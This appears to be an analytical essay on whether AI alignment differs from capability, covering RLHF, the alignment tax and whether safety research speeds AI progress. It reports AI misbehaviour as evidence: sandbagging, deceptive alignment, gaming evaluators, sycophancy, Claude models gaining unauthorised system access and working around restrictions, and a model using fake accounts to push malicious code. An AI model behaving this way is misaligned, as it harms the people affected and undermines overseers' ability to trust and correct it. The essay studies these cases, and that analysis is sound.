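*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment should also exclude capability control, which means setting hard limits on what a system can do, even when someone tries to get around them. For example, detailed advice on making a pathogen more lethal would be off limits in every context. Alignment depends more on context, since a request can be appropriate in a lesson and illegal elsewhere. Christiano's definition similarly excludes measures such as locking an AI in a secure box, which limit the damage it can do without changing what it is trying to do.

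Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of the alignment tax, especially the loss of performance. They cite models' refusals of harmless requests, which they attribute to safety guardrails. If they are right, alignment without capability control would reduce performance only slightly and might improve it, which would make alignment look more like capability research. The evidence is thin, though, because a model may be able to answer a harmless request that it refuses.

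They also say that RLHF at best suppresses unwanted behaviour, so advanced methods can still bring it out. This fits the view that preference training mainly changes a model's propensities. It is weaker evidence on whether the same training can add abilities, because a method that fails to erase old knowledge might still teach something new.

### What a training signal teaches

People who distinguish alignment from capability often appeal to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If this is true, alignment and capability can't be the same property, and making an AI smarter doesn't guarantee that it will have better goals.

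But the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, while "Alignment as AGI" is about what happens to a particular model in training. Two properties can be independent in principle and still improve together in practice. People can have strength without stamina, or the reverse, yet rowing builds both. Similarly, one set of comparisons could make a model both more willing to help and better at programming, which the thesis neither predicts nor rules out.

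We also can't learn from it which motives a model will acquire. Suppose raters always choose the working median function over the broken one. A model could earn the reward by trying to do what the user wants, or by trying to write whatever will pass the checks a rater is likely to run. Only the first is intent alignment. The comparisons can favour the first over the second only if some of them include code that would pass those checks but not do what the user wants, and the raters notice.

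Christiano warns against assuming that a system's motives match the objective it was optimised for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans don't set out to maximise it. Soares expects AIs to end up caring about strange correlates of the training signal, just as humans came to like ice cream, but only when it's frozen.

The most serious objection to these definitions is that even a sound one may describe something that preference data don't teach, or that nobody can observe. Chen and colleagues accept that a model's inputs and outputs may not be enough to establish whether it is aligned, and they call for tools for looking inside it. Soares points out that good answers to moral questions mostly show that a model can predict what people would say or want to hear.

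Some models may deliberately hide an ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. The Codex test is least reliable for these models, which are also the most important to identify. If better prompts and light fine-tuning don't bring out the ability, testers will conclude that the model is incompetent when it is badly misaligned.

Observing a model when little is at stake may not show how it would behave when much is. Soares compares this to making someone the mock dictator of a town to find out whether they would abuse real power over a country. The townspeople can still throw a mock dictator out, so good behaviour in the town is weak evidence about what that person would do with an army.

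Researchers can measure some propensities without knowing a model's motives. The MASK benchmark, for instance, defines honesty in a way that is almost entirely independent of competence. But the score doesn't show why a model is honest, which might be because its operator wants the truth or because it expects someone to check.

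## Do more capable models become better aligned?

Hendrycks argues that aligning a model to people's preferences makes it smarter. Others argue that making models more capable will also align them, because a model that doesn't understand what people want is less capable as a result. If they are right, alignment research and AGI research are much the same activity, as Hendrycks suspects, but this is good news, because building AGI would be a way to make AI safe.

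### The case for capability

*Alignment is capability*, a December 2025 essay on the blog Off-Policy, makes this argument about language models. The argument is appealing because most requests depend on wishes that nobody spells out. Someone who asks for a shorter condolence letter wants it to stay kind, and someone who asks for a program to delete duplicate photos wants to keep one copy of each. A model that misses these wishes does the job badly, however good it is at mathematics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a related claim in early 2023, saying that progress on capabilities had let the company make its systems safer, "and vice versa surprisingly".

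Some failures fit this account well. Christiano rejects the general claim but accepts that a smarter AI is less likely to crash a car, or to start a war by misunderstanding the strategic situation. Models may also misbehave because they are unsure what their operators want. When researchers gave a model the chance to make an insider trade, it misbehaved nearly 0% of the time if the system prompt strongly discouraged the trade, and nearly 100% of the time if the prompt strongly encouraged it. Perhaps a more capable model would work out that it shouldn't make the trade without a reminder. But this model was following its instructions rather than any firm objection to insider trading, since it almost always made the trade when encouraged to.

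If "capability" includes doing what people want, then alignment is part of capability by definition, and we can't use the argument to predict how AI will behave. If capability is what a system can do when someone directs it well, then understanding a user's wishes is a capability, but acting on them is a propensity. The argument then also needs the premise that a system that knows what people want will do it.

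Base models learn a great deal about what people want from the text they are trained on, but they don't behave like assistants until developers give them further training. A more capable base model might need less of this further training, or respond to it better, but that wouldn't show that capability brings alignment by itself.

### Safety at a given level of capability

In a forum discussion of Altman's remark, Christiano replied that the relevant question is how safe AI systems are once they reach a given level of capability. Weak systems pose almost no risk of catastrophe, however much safety work has been done, because they couldn't do great harm even if they tried. Faster progress on capabilities brings more capable systems sooner, while safety work lowers the risk from future systems at a given level of capability.

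Christiano could imagine a stage at which systems are smart enough to kill people but get less dangerous as they get smarter, for example because they get better at defending people against other AIs. In 2023 he thought the world was obviously not at that stage. Even if that stage comes, a weaker system that was never going to kill anyone wouldn't become safer by reaching it.

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. Suppose the older model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, but only one in 1,000 of those actions does serious damage because the model lacks the skill to carry out the rest. The newer model takes a harmful action once in 50,000 tasks, but one in 20 does serious damage. Harmful actions are a fifth as common, yet the chance of serious damage per task has risen from one in ten million to one in a million. If people also give the newer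 model ten times as many tasks, the expected number of serious accidents is 100 times higher.

The numbers are invented, but both factors are realistic. In Anthropic's test of covert side tasks, the monitor caught most of the smaller model's attempts. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, also warns that misalignment could become more dangerous as systems gain autonomy, tools and access to places where mistakes matter.

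### Understanding and caring

Researchers had already argued at length about whether a model that understands human values is any closer to being aligned. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asked whether GPT-4's behavior should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. Barnett agreed that they had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values, but thought they had expected it to be hard to specify those values, that is, to produce an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones.

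GPT-4 seemed well on the way to providing a reliable way to judge whether an outcome was good. Anybody could ask it, and its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's. It also generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. In a 2017 talk, Soares had illustrated the danger of following instructions literally with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

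Barnett added that none of this shows GPT-4 cares about human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care, which means getting something into its preferences as opposed to its predictive model of the world. He said the complexity of human values makes this harder. He had never thought that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what a person would give a thumbs-up. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need them, but a lack of them isn't what stops anyone from building it.

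Barnett quotes a passage from MIRI's 2017 technical agenda that makes the same point with evolution: people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not then find contraceptives abhorrent. Similarly, a better understanding of writers would help the model that reads a user's short story give more useful honest feedback, but it would also help the model work out which praise the user most wants to hear.

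Others in the discussion thought Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss what language models had changed. Developers could now point to something like human values with an instruction as short as "ask GPT what is good." A critic answered that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment. But a stranger lacks context and would be slower and less intelligent than the system asking for advice. A language model built into the system would have none of these drawbacks. If developers build AGI from parts that already contain concepts of human values, they have something to aim at, although aiming at it is hard with current tools for interpreting and steering models.

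Another participant explained why this may help less than it seems to. As a model's knowledge of the world improves, it takes less information to specify any goal in terms of that knowledge, including the wrong goals. Suppose that training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that the model learns it. If the right goal takes 30 bits and a wrong one takes 20, the wrong one is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. A better world model might reduce these to 15 bits and 5, but the difference is still 10 bits, so the wrong goal is still about 1,000 times as likely.

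Training would normally remove wrong goals that lead to bad behaviour, but it might leave others in place, because a model with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Nobody can yet count the bits for a real model, so the calculation shows only that a model that understands human values better isn't necessarily more likely to adopt them.

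One commenter raised a good objection to MIRI's side as well, asking how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts what people value and has no such preferences of its own. Developers can change a model's behaviour, for example by making it less sycophantic, and the commenter took this as real evidence of control over its motivations. If a model acted as if it cared in every situation anyone could devise, it would be hard to say what was missing. The distinction between predicting values and holding them matters in practice when the behaviour that training rewards differs from what people want.

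### What training rewards

In a Hacker News discussion of *Alignment is capability*, the commenter godelski argued that this difference is built into RLHF, because raters can't penalise mistakes they don't notice. GavCo, who defended the essay, replied that an ability to deceive isn't the same as deceptive alignment. GavCo argued that an AI that could never deceive anyone would be useless at the party game *Among Us*, and that well-meaning people sometimes deceive. GavCo saw no plausible way for current training to produce a model that fakes its entire character, at least when developers try to give it a coherent sense of self based on human values.

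godelski replied with the example of a maths test. If the examiner looks only at the final answer, a student can get full marks through two mistakes that cancel out, or by cheating. An examiner who also reads the working is harder to fool.

A model can become more capable without becoming better aligned just by learning to satisfy its evaluators. It doesn't need a secret plan, and GavCo is right that being able to deceive doesn't make a model a schemer. Training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals, because a model that misunderstands how sorting works will fail the tests, while one that aims only to pass them may not. Developers can also easily measure success at mathematics and programming, which requires capability, but they have no equally easy measure of whether a model is aligned in general.

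Greater capability may make this problem worse. Suppose a rater tests median functions only on sorted lists. A weak model that leaves out the sorting step earns its reward by luck, but a stronger one might detect what the rater tests and write functions just to pass. The stronger model would also be better at writing a function that works on every list, so its capability doesn't determine which way of earning the reward it learns.

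Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem in everyday work. Models were improving faster at making their output seem good than at making it good, especially on tasks that are hard to check. Users would think a project was going well and find out later that it wasn't. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but had systematic limits.

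Such models can still be improving overall. Suppose users believe that 70% of a model's research summaries are sound when 60% are, and that 90% of its successor's are sound when 75% are. The newer model is more useful, but users now overestimate it by 15 percentage points instead of 10. A benchmark that relied on users' impressions would show a 20-point improvement when the actual improvement was 15 points. The essay reports an impression from experience with these systems and doesn't measure the gap, so it doesn't establish a rate.

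### How recent models have behaved

The most serious public evidence about current models comes from tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

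These incidents seem to have been rare. After a first search missed one of them, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a meaningful rate of misbehaviour, though, because the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of those transcripts.

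Someone who thinks more capable models are better aligned could attribute the incidents to confusion, since a more perceptive model might have realised that the systems were real. Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports a critic's complaint that the company had sent Congress a letter telling it to see the incidents as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

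Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) blames poor operational security but also names two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It is not obvious that more intelligence would fix either, since a smarter model may be better at recognising bad justifications but can also produce more convincing ones.

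That post also covers an incident from testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better.

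The improvement in newer models doesn't settle whether capability brings alignment, because it has several possible explanations. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether it came from better training or from the newer models' awareness that someone was testing them. If it came from better training, developers improved the models' behaviour by working on it, and greater capability alone didn't produce the change. If it came from test awareness, greater capability may have improved only how the models act when they think someone is watching. The newer models might also understand better what people want, as *Alignment is capability* would predict, but comparing finished models can't separate this explanation from the others.

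In March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence that the model was aligned.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Cotra also notes that after the year's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. If they had expected more capability training to fix the problem, they would have had no reason to slow it down. Cotra cites researchers and industry leaders, including Christiano, who believe the risk of losing control of AI is now urgent enough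 to justify slowing its development.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less severe cases from tests and from the company's own use of Claude. The model took actions on real websites that it should not have taken, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

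These smaller cases are useful evidence because a model usually has to notice a restriction to work around it, so a simple lack of ability can hardly explain them. Claude may still have misunderstood what the restrictions were for. A model trying to finish a task can mistake a limit in a tool for a technical fault when its operators meant it as a rule. Understanding the operators' intentions better would help with that kind of mistake, provided the model cared more about the rule than about finishing the task.

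### Why the risk still seemed low

Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment has risen while its models have become much more capable. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's document. We would expect the opposite if capability made models safer overall, although Anthropic may also have raised its estimate because it had learned more about its models.

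Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with a claim about capability, that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It later makes claims about alignment, including that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The report lists as a limitation that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

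Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

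If METR is right, more capability would weaken the main reason for thinking these models safe. Other evidence suggests that this reason may not last long. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

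### When capability and alignment come apart

Alignment is not the same as capability if a model can know what people want, be able to do it, and still do something else. This is close to the test that Chen and colleagues proposed for Codex in 2021, and models have failed it in minor ways for years. Sycophancy is the most familiar example, and it tended to increase with capability in the 2023 and 2024 models that Ren and colleagues studied. Claude's workarounds in 2026 are probably examples too, though it isn't certain that Claude understood what its operators intended in each case.

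A more modest claim is that alignment tends to improve as models become more capable. To refute it, researchers would have to show that successive generations behave no better, or worse, in situations they don't recognise as tests. They would also have to separate the effect of capability from that of alignment training, for instance by giving models of different sizes the same training and comparing their behaviour. The comparisons of Mythos 5 with newer models meet neither condition, so the claim could still be true of many ordinary kinds of misbehaviour.

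Of the ways capability and alignment could separate, Yudkowsky and Christiano worry most about a highly capable model that behaves well in every test and pursues other goals once it can get away with it. Such a model would get excellent scores for both capability and alignment. Nobody has shown that any released model is like this. CSIS points out that the most alarming behaviour has appeared only in deliberately constructed stress tests, but that the researchers who ran them can't fully explain it or confidently prevent it.

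## Should safety researchers avoid work that also raises capability?

If preference training does make models more capable, whether safety researchers should avoid it depends on what else the work achieves and how much harm the extra capability does. Hendrycks and Christiano argued about this in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, in the same forum discussion where Christiano answered Altman's remark about safety and capability helping each other.

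Hendrycks and Christiano both want safety to advance faster than capability. Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should try to minimize their work's side effects on general capability. Christiano thinks that avoiding all work that also raises capability would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for a short delay.

### A rule or a trade-off?

Hendrycks thought researchers would still have enough work under his rule. In his view, most research on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) does not improve general capability, and the same is true of research on transparency, the detection of hidden backdoors and, so far, honesty.

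Christiano proposed weighing the two effects instead. He would value a piece of research at roughly

safety progress − X · acceleration

where X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. He said he would rather have 10 units of safety and 1 of capability than 1 unit of safety and none of capability, where a unit is an amount of progress that takes similar labour to achieve. If we count each unit of capability as one unit of acceleration, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1. The first is better as long as X is below 9. Someone who thinks that a unit of capability does more harm than 9 units of safety can repair should choose the second.

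Hendrycks accepts that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but doubts that researchers should choose their work by estimating that balance case by case. A driver who wants to avoid hurting anyone may do better by following the speed limit than by working out the ideal speed for each street. Researchers face uncertainty, competition and large incentives to make models more powerful, so their estimates will tend to favour the work they already want to do.

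Suppose the team that expects 10 units of safety and 1 of capability is too optimistic about both, and the project really yields 5 and 3. By the formula, it is then better than the cautious project only if 5 − 3X is more than 1, so X must be below 1.33. Under the team's original estimates, the break-even rate was 9.

A strict rule can also lead to poor choices. If researchers only maximised the ratio of safety to capability, they would prefer any project that didn't raise capability to any project that did, even if the first did very little for safety. Hendrycks conceded that he might just be particularly risk-averse.

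Christiano also complained that nobody had produced a reasonable estimate to justify so much concern about these side effects. He roughly guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored the side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or about five weeks over ten years. He reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power.

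This estimate is for typical research, and a few ideas may matter far more than the rest. Another participant suggested that RLHF was one of them. Christiano answered that any speedup from people concerned about safety had come mostly from deliberately training larger models, especially GPT-3. He was therefore more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building bigger models sooner in order to study their safety. Such work has larger side effects, and researchers can do much of it later, once more capable models exist anyway.

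### Capability and commercial value

Hendrycks's main example of harm was InstructGPT. He argued that an alignment team's work on it had led to ChatGPT much sooner, which pushed Google to compete and drew billions of dollars into AGI projects.

The example fits Hendrycks's rule awkwardly. When Christiano objected that people were using "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, Hendrycks said he meant general skills that researchers can measure, such as reasoning, planning and prediction. He thought that making a system safer could also hasten its use, but that this effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. Yet the harm he described came through a popular product and the investment that followed. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, so a researcher who checked only those would have found no gain in general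 capabilities. But Hendrycks's list of general capabilities also includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, and InstructGPT was plainly better at both.

The physicist Michael Nielsen drew a broader conclusion the same year, calling practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He thinks newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on their inside pages if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for offensive posts in 2016. Customers and investors find a well-behaved model more attractive, and governments find it easier to accept.

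On this view, research can speed up AI development without making any model smarter. Training a model to give honest rather than flattering feedback on a short story adds no skill, but it may make the product easier to sell. Christiano made a similar point about honesty, noting that companies were reluctant to release systems that confidently said false things. Hendrycks replied that accuracy is a capability but honesty isn't. His distinction separates honesty from general capability, but honesty can still make a product more valuable. Machine ethics, his preferred alternative, has the same problem, because a chatbot that reliably behaves ethically is also a better product.

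Nielsen described a dilemma in which practical work may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, but may also bring dangerous ones closer. He did not conclude that everyone should stop. Hendrycks has good reason to restrict his rule to general capability, because avoiding every kind of acceleration would rule out nearly all safety research that works well enough for someone to use. But the restriction leaves out what was probably the main way InstructGPT sped up AI development.

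### When is extra time worth most?

Christiano's formula uses one exchange rate for all acceleration. In 2022, Soares questioned this with a model of how long alignment might take to solve. Suppose the problem needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, because each step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if that research also completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

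In this model, losing one year does no harm because the remaining 25 are enough, but no amount of parallel work can make up for losing a second year. Soares was responding to people who justify their research by saying that it advances alignment more than capability. He thinks they mostly speed up work that many people could do later, and use up time that theoretical work needs. His examples of slow theoretical work are general relativity and the rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where someone had to spend years finding the right concepts.

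Soares doesn't endorse a ban either. He would accept some risk that work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and pursue goals, will advance capability, because progress in the field is slow and sequential and its researchers are less likely to publish something dangerous.

Christiano thinks the great majority of effective safety work will happen later, when people can study systems that are close to being dangerous and that actually deceive their overseers or game their rewards. If so, a month lost in 2022 would matter much less than a month lost just before AGI.

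Christiano adds that some of the lost time may be regained later. If developers hold off from making models useful, people will underestimate what the models can do, and progress may be faster and more abrupt once they find out. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Using it up early would speed up progress now and slow it later, when he thinks extra time is more valuable.

Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, criticizes the overhang argument in *What just happened?* (2026) because it can justify speeding up almost anything, as long as something else is supposed to limit progress later. People have used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, which leaves hardware as the main remaining limit. But companies are now spending enormous sums on hardware, and many safety researchers, including Christiano, take seriously the idea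 that AI could soon improve itself through better software alone. If that happened, a shortage of chips would not make up for the time lost to earlier speedups. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight and disagrees with much of the essay, accepts that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains why he worked on the method from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to work on harder problems, such as supervising models whose work people can't easily judge, and the methods he had in mind for them also depended on learning from expensive human feedback. Many researchers thought even the simple version was impractical, and there was little point in arguing about how it would eventually fail until someone had built it.

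As for the harm, he wrote that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed it later. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is just over three days.

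Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this far too low. In the comments on the post, he estimated that ChatGPT had had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of the chatbot's success to RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment at $200 to $500 billion a year, which made the extra $10 billion only 2 to 5% of the total. Christiano was happy to accept that.

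Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the money sped up AGI. Christiano thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and so sped it up three to five times as much.

Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's few days cover only his own contribution, so the two men's estimates are closer than they first look. All of these numbers are guesses. Habryka was at least as worried about the race ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into, which the numbers don't measure well. He expected that race to make regulation harder.

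### Would supervised training have done as well?

Much of the disagreement is about what OpenAI could have released without RLHF. Christiano thought that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

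Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. He thought the second was only modestly better. One user who had tried the older model found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue. Others noted that the two models might also have differed in pretraining data.

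Both models in this comparison had learned from people's preferences, because reviewers had ranked the outputs that text-davinci-002 learned to imitate. If the models were about equally good, reinforcement learning may have added little, but the preferences could still have mattered a great deal.

Habryka soon had another example in Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka took this to mean that RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell. Other participants thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Users were also attacking it through its web search, which ChatGPT didn't have.

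One of them suggested that RLHF only modestly improves a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, RLHF sped up AI mainly by changing what models tended to do, as Nielsen's argument would suggest, and less by making them smarter. That would support the complaint that alignment research hastened AGI, but it would undermine the explanation "Alignment as AGI" gives for how this happened.

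*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also includes a warning consistent with Hendrycks's view. Christiano says people should reject any vague association between "RLHF progress" and "alignment progress", and that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research or good for the world. He thinks researchers should be able to argue that their work addresses an important failure. His examples include getting correct answers where overseers can't judge them, and fixing cases where a model seems to know what people want but does something else. Using RLHF to make a model better at summarising would not qualify just because it uses the same method.

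### Alignment that pays for itself

Some researchers see the overlap with capability as an advantage. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), from the technology company AE Studio, argues that the best alignment method would also improve models so much that developers would have to adopt it to stay competitive, even if they cared nothing about safety. AE Studio cites RLHF as an early and imperfect example.

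The company had also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities than they turned out to be. Hendrycks's rule was therefore unpopular among these researchers, though they are not neutral judges of it, since their own work might break it.

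Whether RLHF has a negative alignment tax depends on the baseline. Suppose a base model scores 50 on some measure of usefulness, a model trained to be helpful and harmless scores 60, and one trained only to be helpful scores 62. Alignment has raised the score by 10 points relative to the base model, but harmlessness training has lowered it by 2 relative to the helpful-only model. A commenter on the essay objected on these grounds, arguing that raters who ignored harmlessness would probably produce a more capable model. A developer who cares only about capability would choose the model that scores 62, so competition encourages helpfulness training but not harmlessness training. In practice, companies also want to avoid scandals, so they have a reason to keep some harmlessness training.

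A second commenter pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while safe AGI remains harder to build than dangerous AGI. Christiano's warning also applies here. Competition will spread a method that makes models more useful, whether or not it addresses the failures that could lead to catastrophe. AE Studio admits that RLHF probably won't scale, and that people may present capability gains as safety progress.

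### When safety comes with scale

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to avoid problems that track general capability, but Khoja's ideal training would tie every safety property to capability. By Ren and colleagues' test, the best possible result for safety research would therefore look like a problem to avoid.

The two ideas are compatible if researchers use the test only to decide where more help is needed now. Someone has to develop the training that ties safety to capability, and once it works, safety researchers can move on. In 2023, Hendrycks said something similar about image recognition. Making models robust to adversarial attacks tended to lower their ordinary accuracy, so it was good safety work. If it ever became the best way to raise accuracy, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and safety researchers should leave it to them.

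On this reading, though, early RLHF looks better than Hendrycks allows. Models' scores on instruction-following probably came to track capability because the models were trained to follow instructions. A researcher who applied the test before that training existed would have found that instruction-following was a neglected problem, and would have had to stop working on it only after succeeding.

Khoja hopes that gains in capability will bring safety with them, while AE Studio hopes that methods that improve safety will also raise capability. A method could achieve the first without the second. For example, training might teach models of every size to use whatever they know to be more honest. Larger models would then be more honest because they know more, but the training wouldn't make any model smarter. Such a method would satisfy Hendrycks's rule.

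### Now that the laboratories all use it

By 2026, the leading laboratories used preference training as a standard part of building models, so the case against safety researchers working on it was more that it wasted their time than that it did harm by speeding up AI. In his reply to Ngo, Marks says that researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety can often take over alignment work that also improves products.

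Christiano made a version of this argument about RLHF, saying that somebody else would have developed it. Ngo's history in *What just happened?* makes that less convincing. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who described their work as alignment research helped to build large language models and then added RLHF. Geoffrey Irving, who had led such work at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, where he helped to start its first large language model and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. If the "somebody else" is another safety researcher making the same excuse, each can truthfully say that holding back alone would change little, even if it might have changed a lot had they all done so. The size of that effect is uncertain, since other researchers would probably have discovered the method eventually.

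Ngo argued in 2024 that nobody can reliably sort research into alignment and capabilities by its effects, because important discoveries tend to be useful in many areas and researchers who disagree about the main dangers will also disagree about which effects are good. He suggested favouring work that aims to understand how models think, or to prevent their worst behaviour, over work that improves average performance. By 2026 he had given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he objects that safety researchers justified what they wanted to do with uncheckable claims about what would otherwise have happened. He wants the community to treat such claims as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity.

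Marks replied that alignment progress will inevitably make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. Critics who show that alignment work sped up AI therefore still have to weigh its benefits before condemning it, and Marks thinks current models could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly don't. Ngo answered that people can't evaluate such counterfactuals reliably. But the claim that RLHF brought AGI forward by weeks or months is just as hard to check, so Ngo's objection weakens both the case for the work and the case against it.

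People now make the same argument about other work. Ngo, like Hendrycks, thinks scalable oversight could remove an important obstacle to capability. Some safety researchers want to deliberately improve particular skills, such as philosophical reasoning, so that AI can help with alignment. Critics in a forum debate in the second half of 2026 replied that poor judgement on questions without clear answers also holds back AI research in general, so better judgement would speed up that research as well as alignment.

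A defender of the idea answered that laboratories already work so hard on general research skills that outsiders can add little. On that view, the side effects of safety research matter most when they improve skills that would help an AI take control and that no company is trying to teach, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to contain it. Improving such a skill might barely change an AI's score on a benchmark of general capability.
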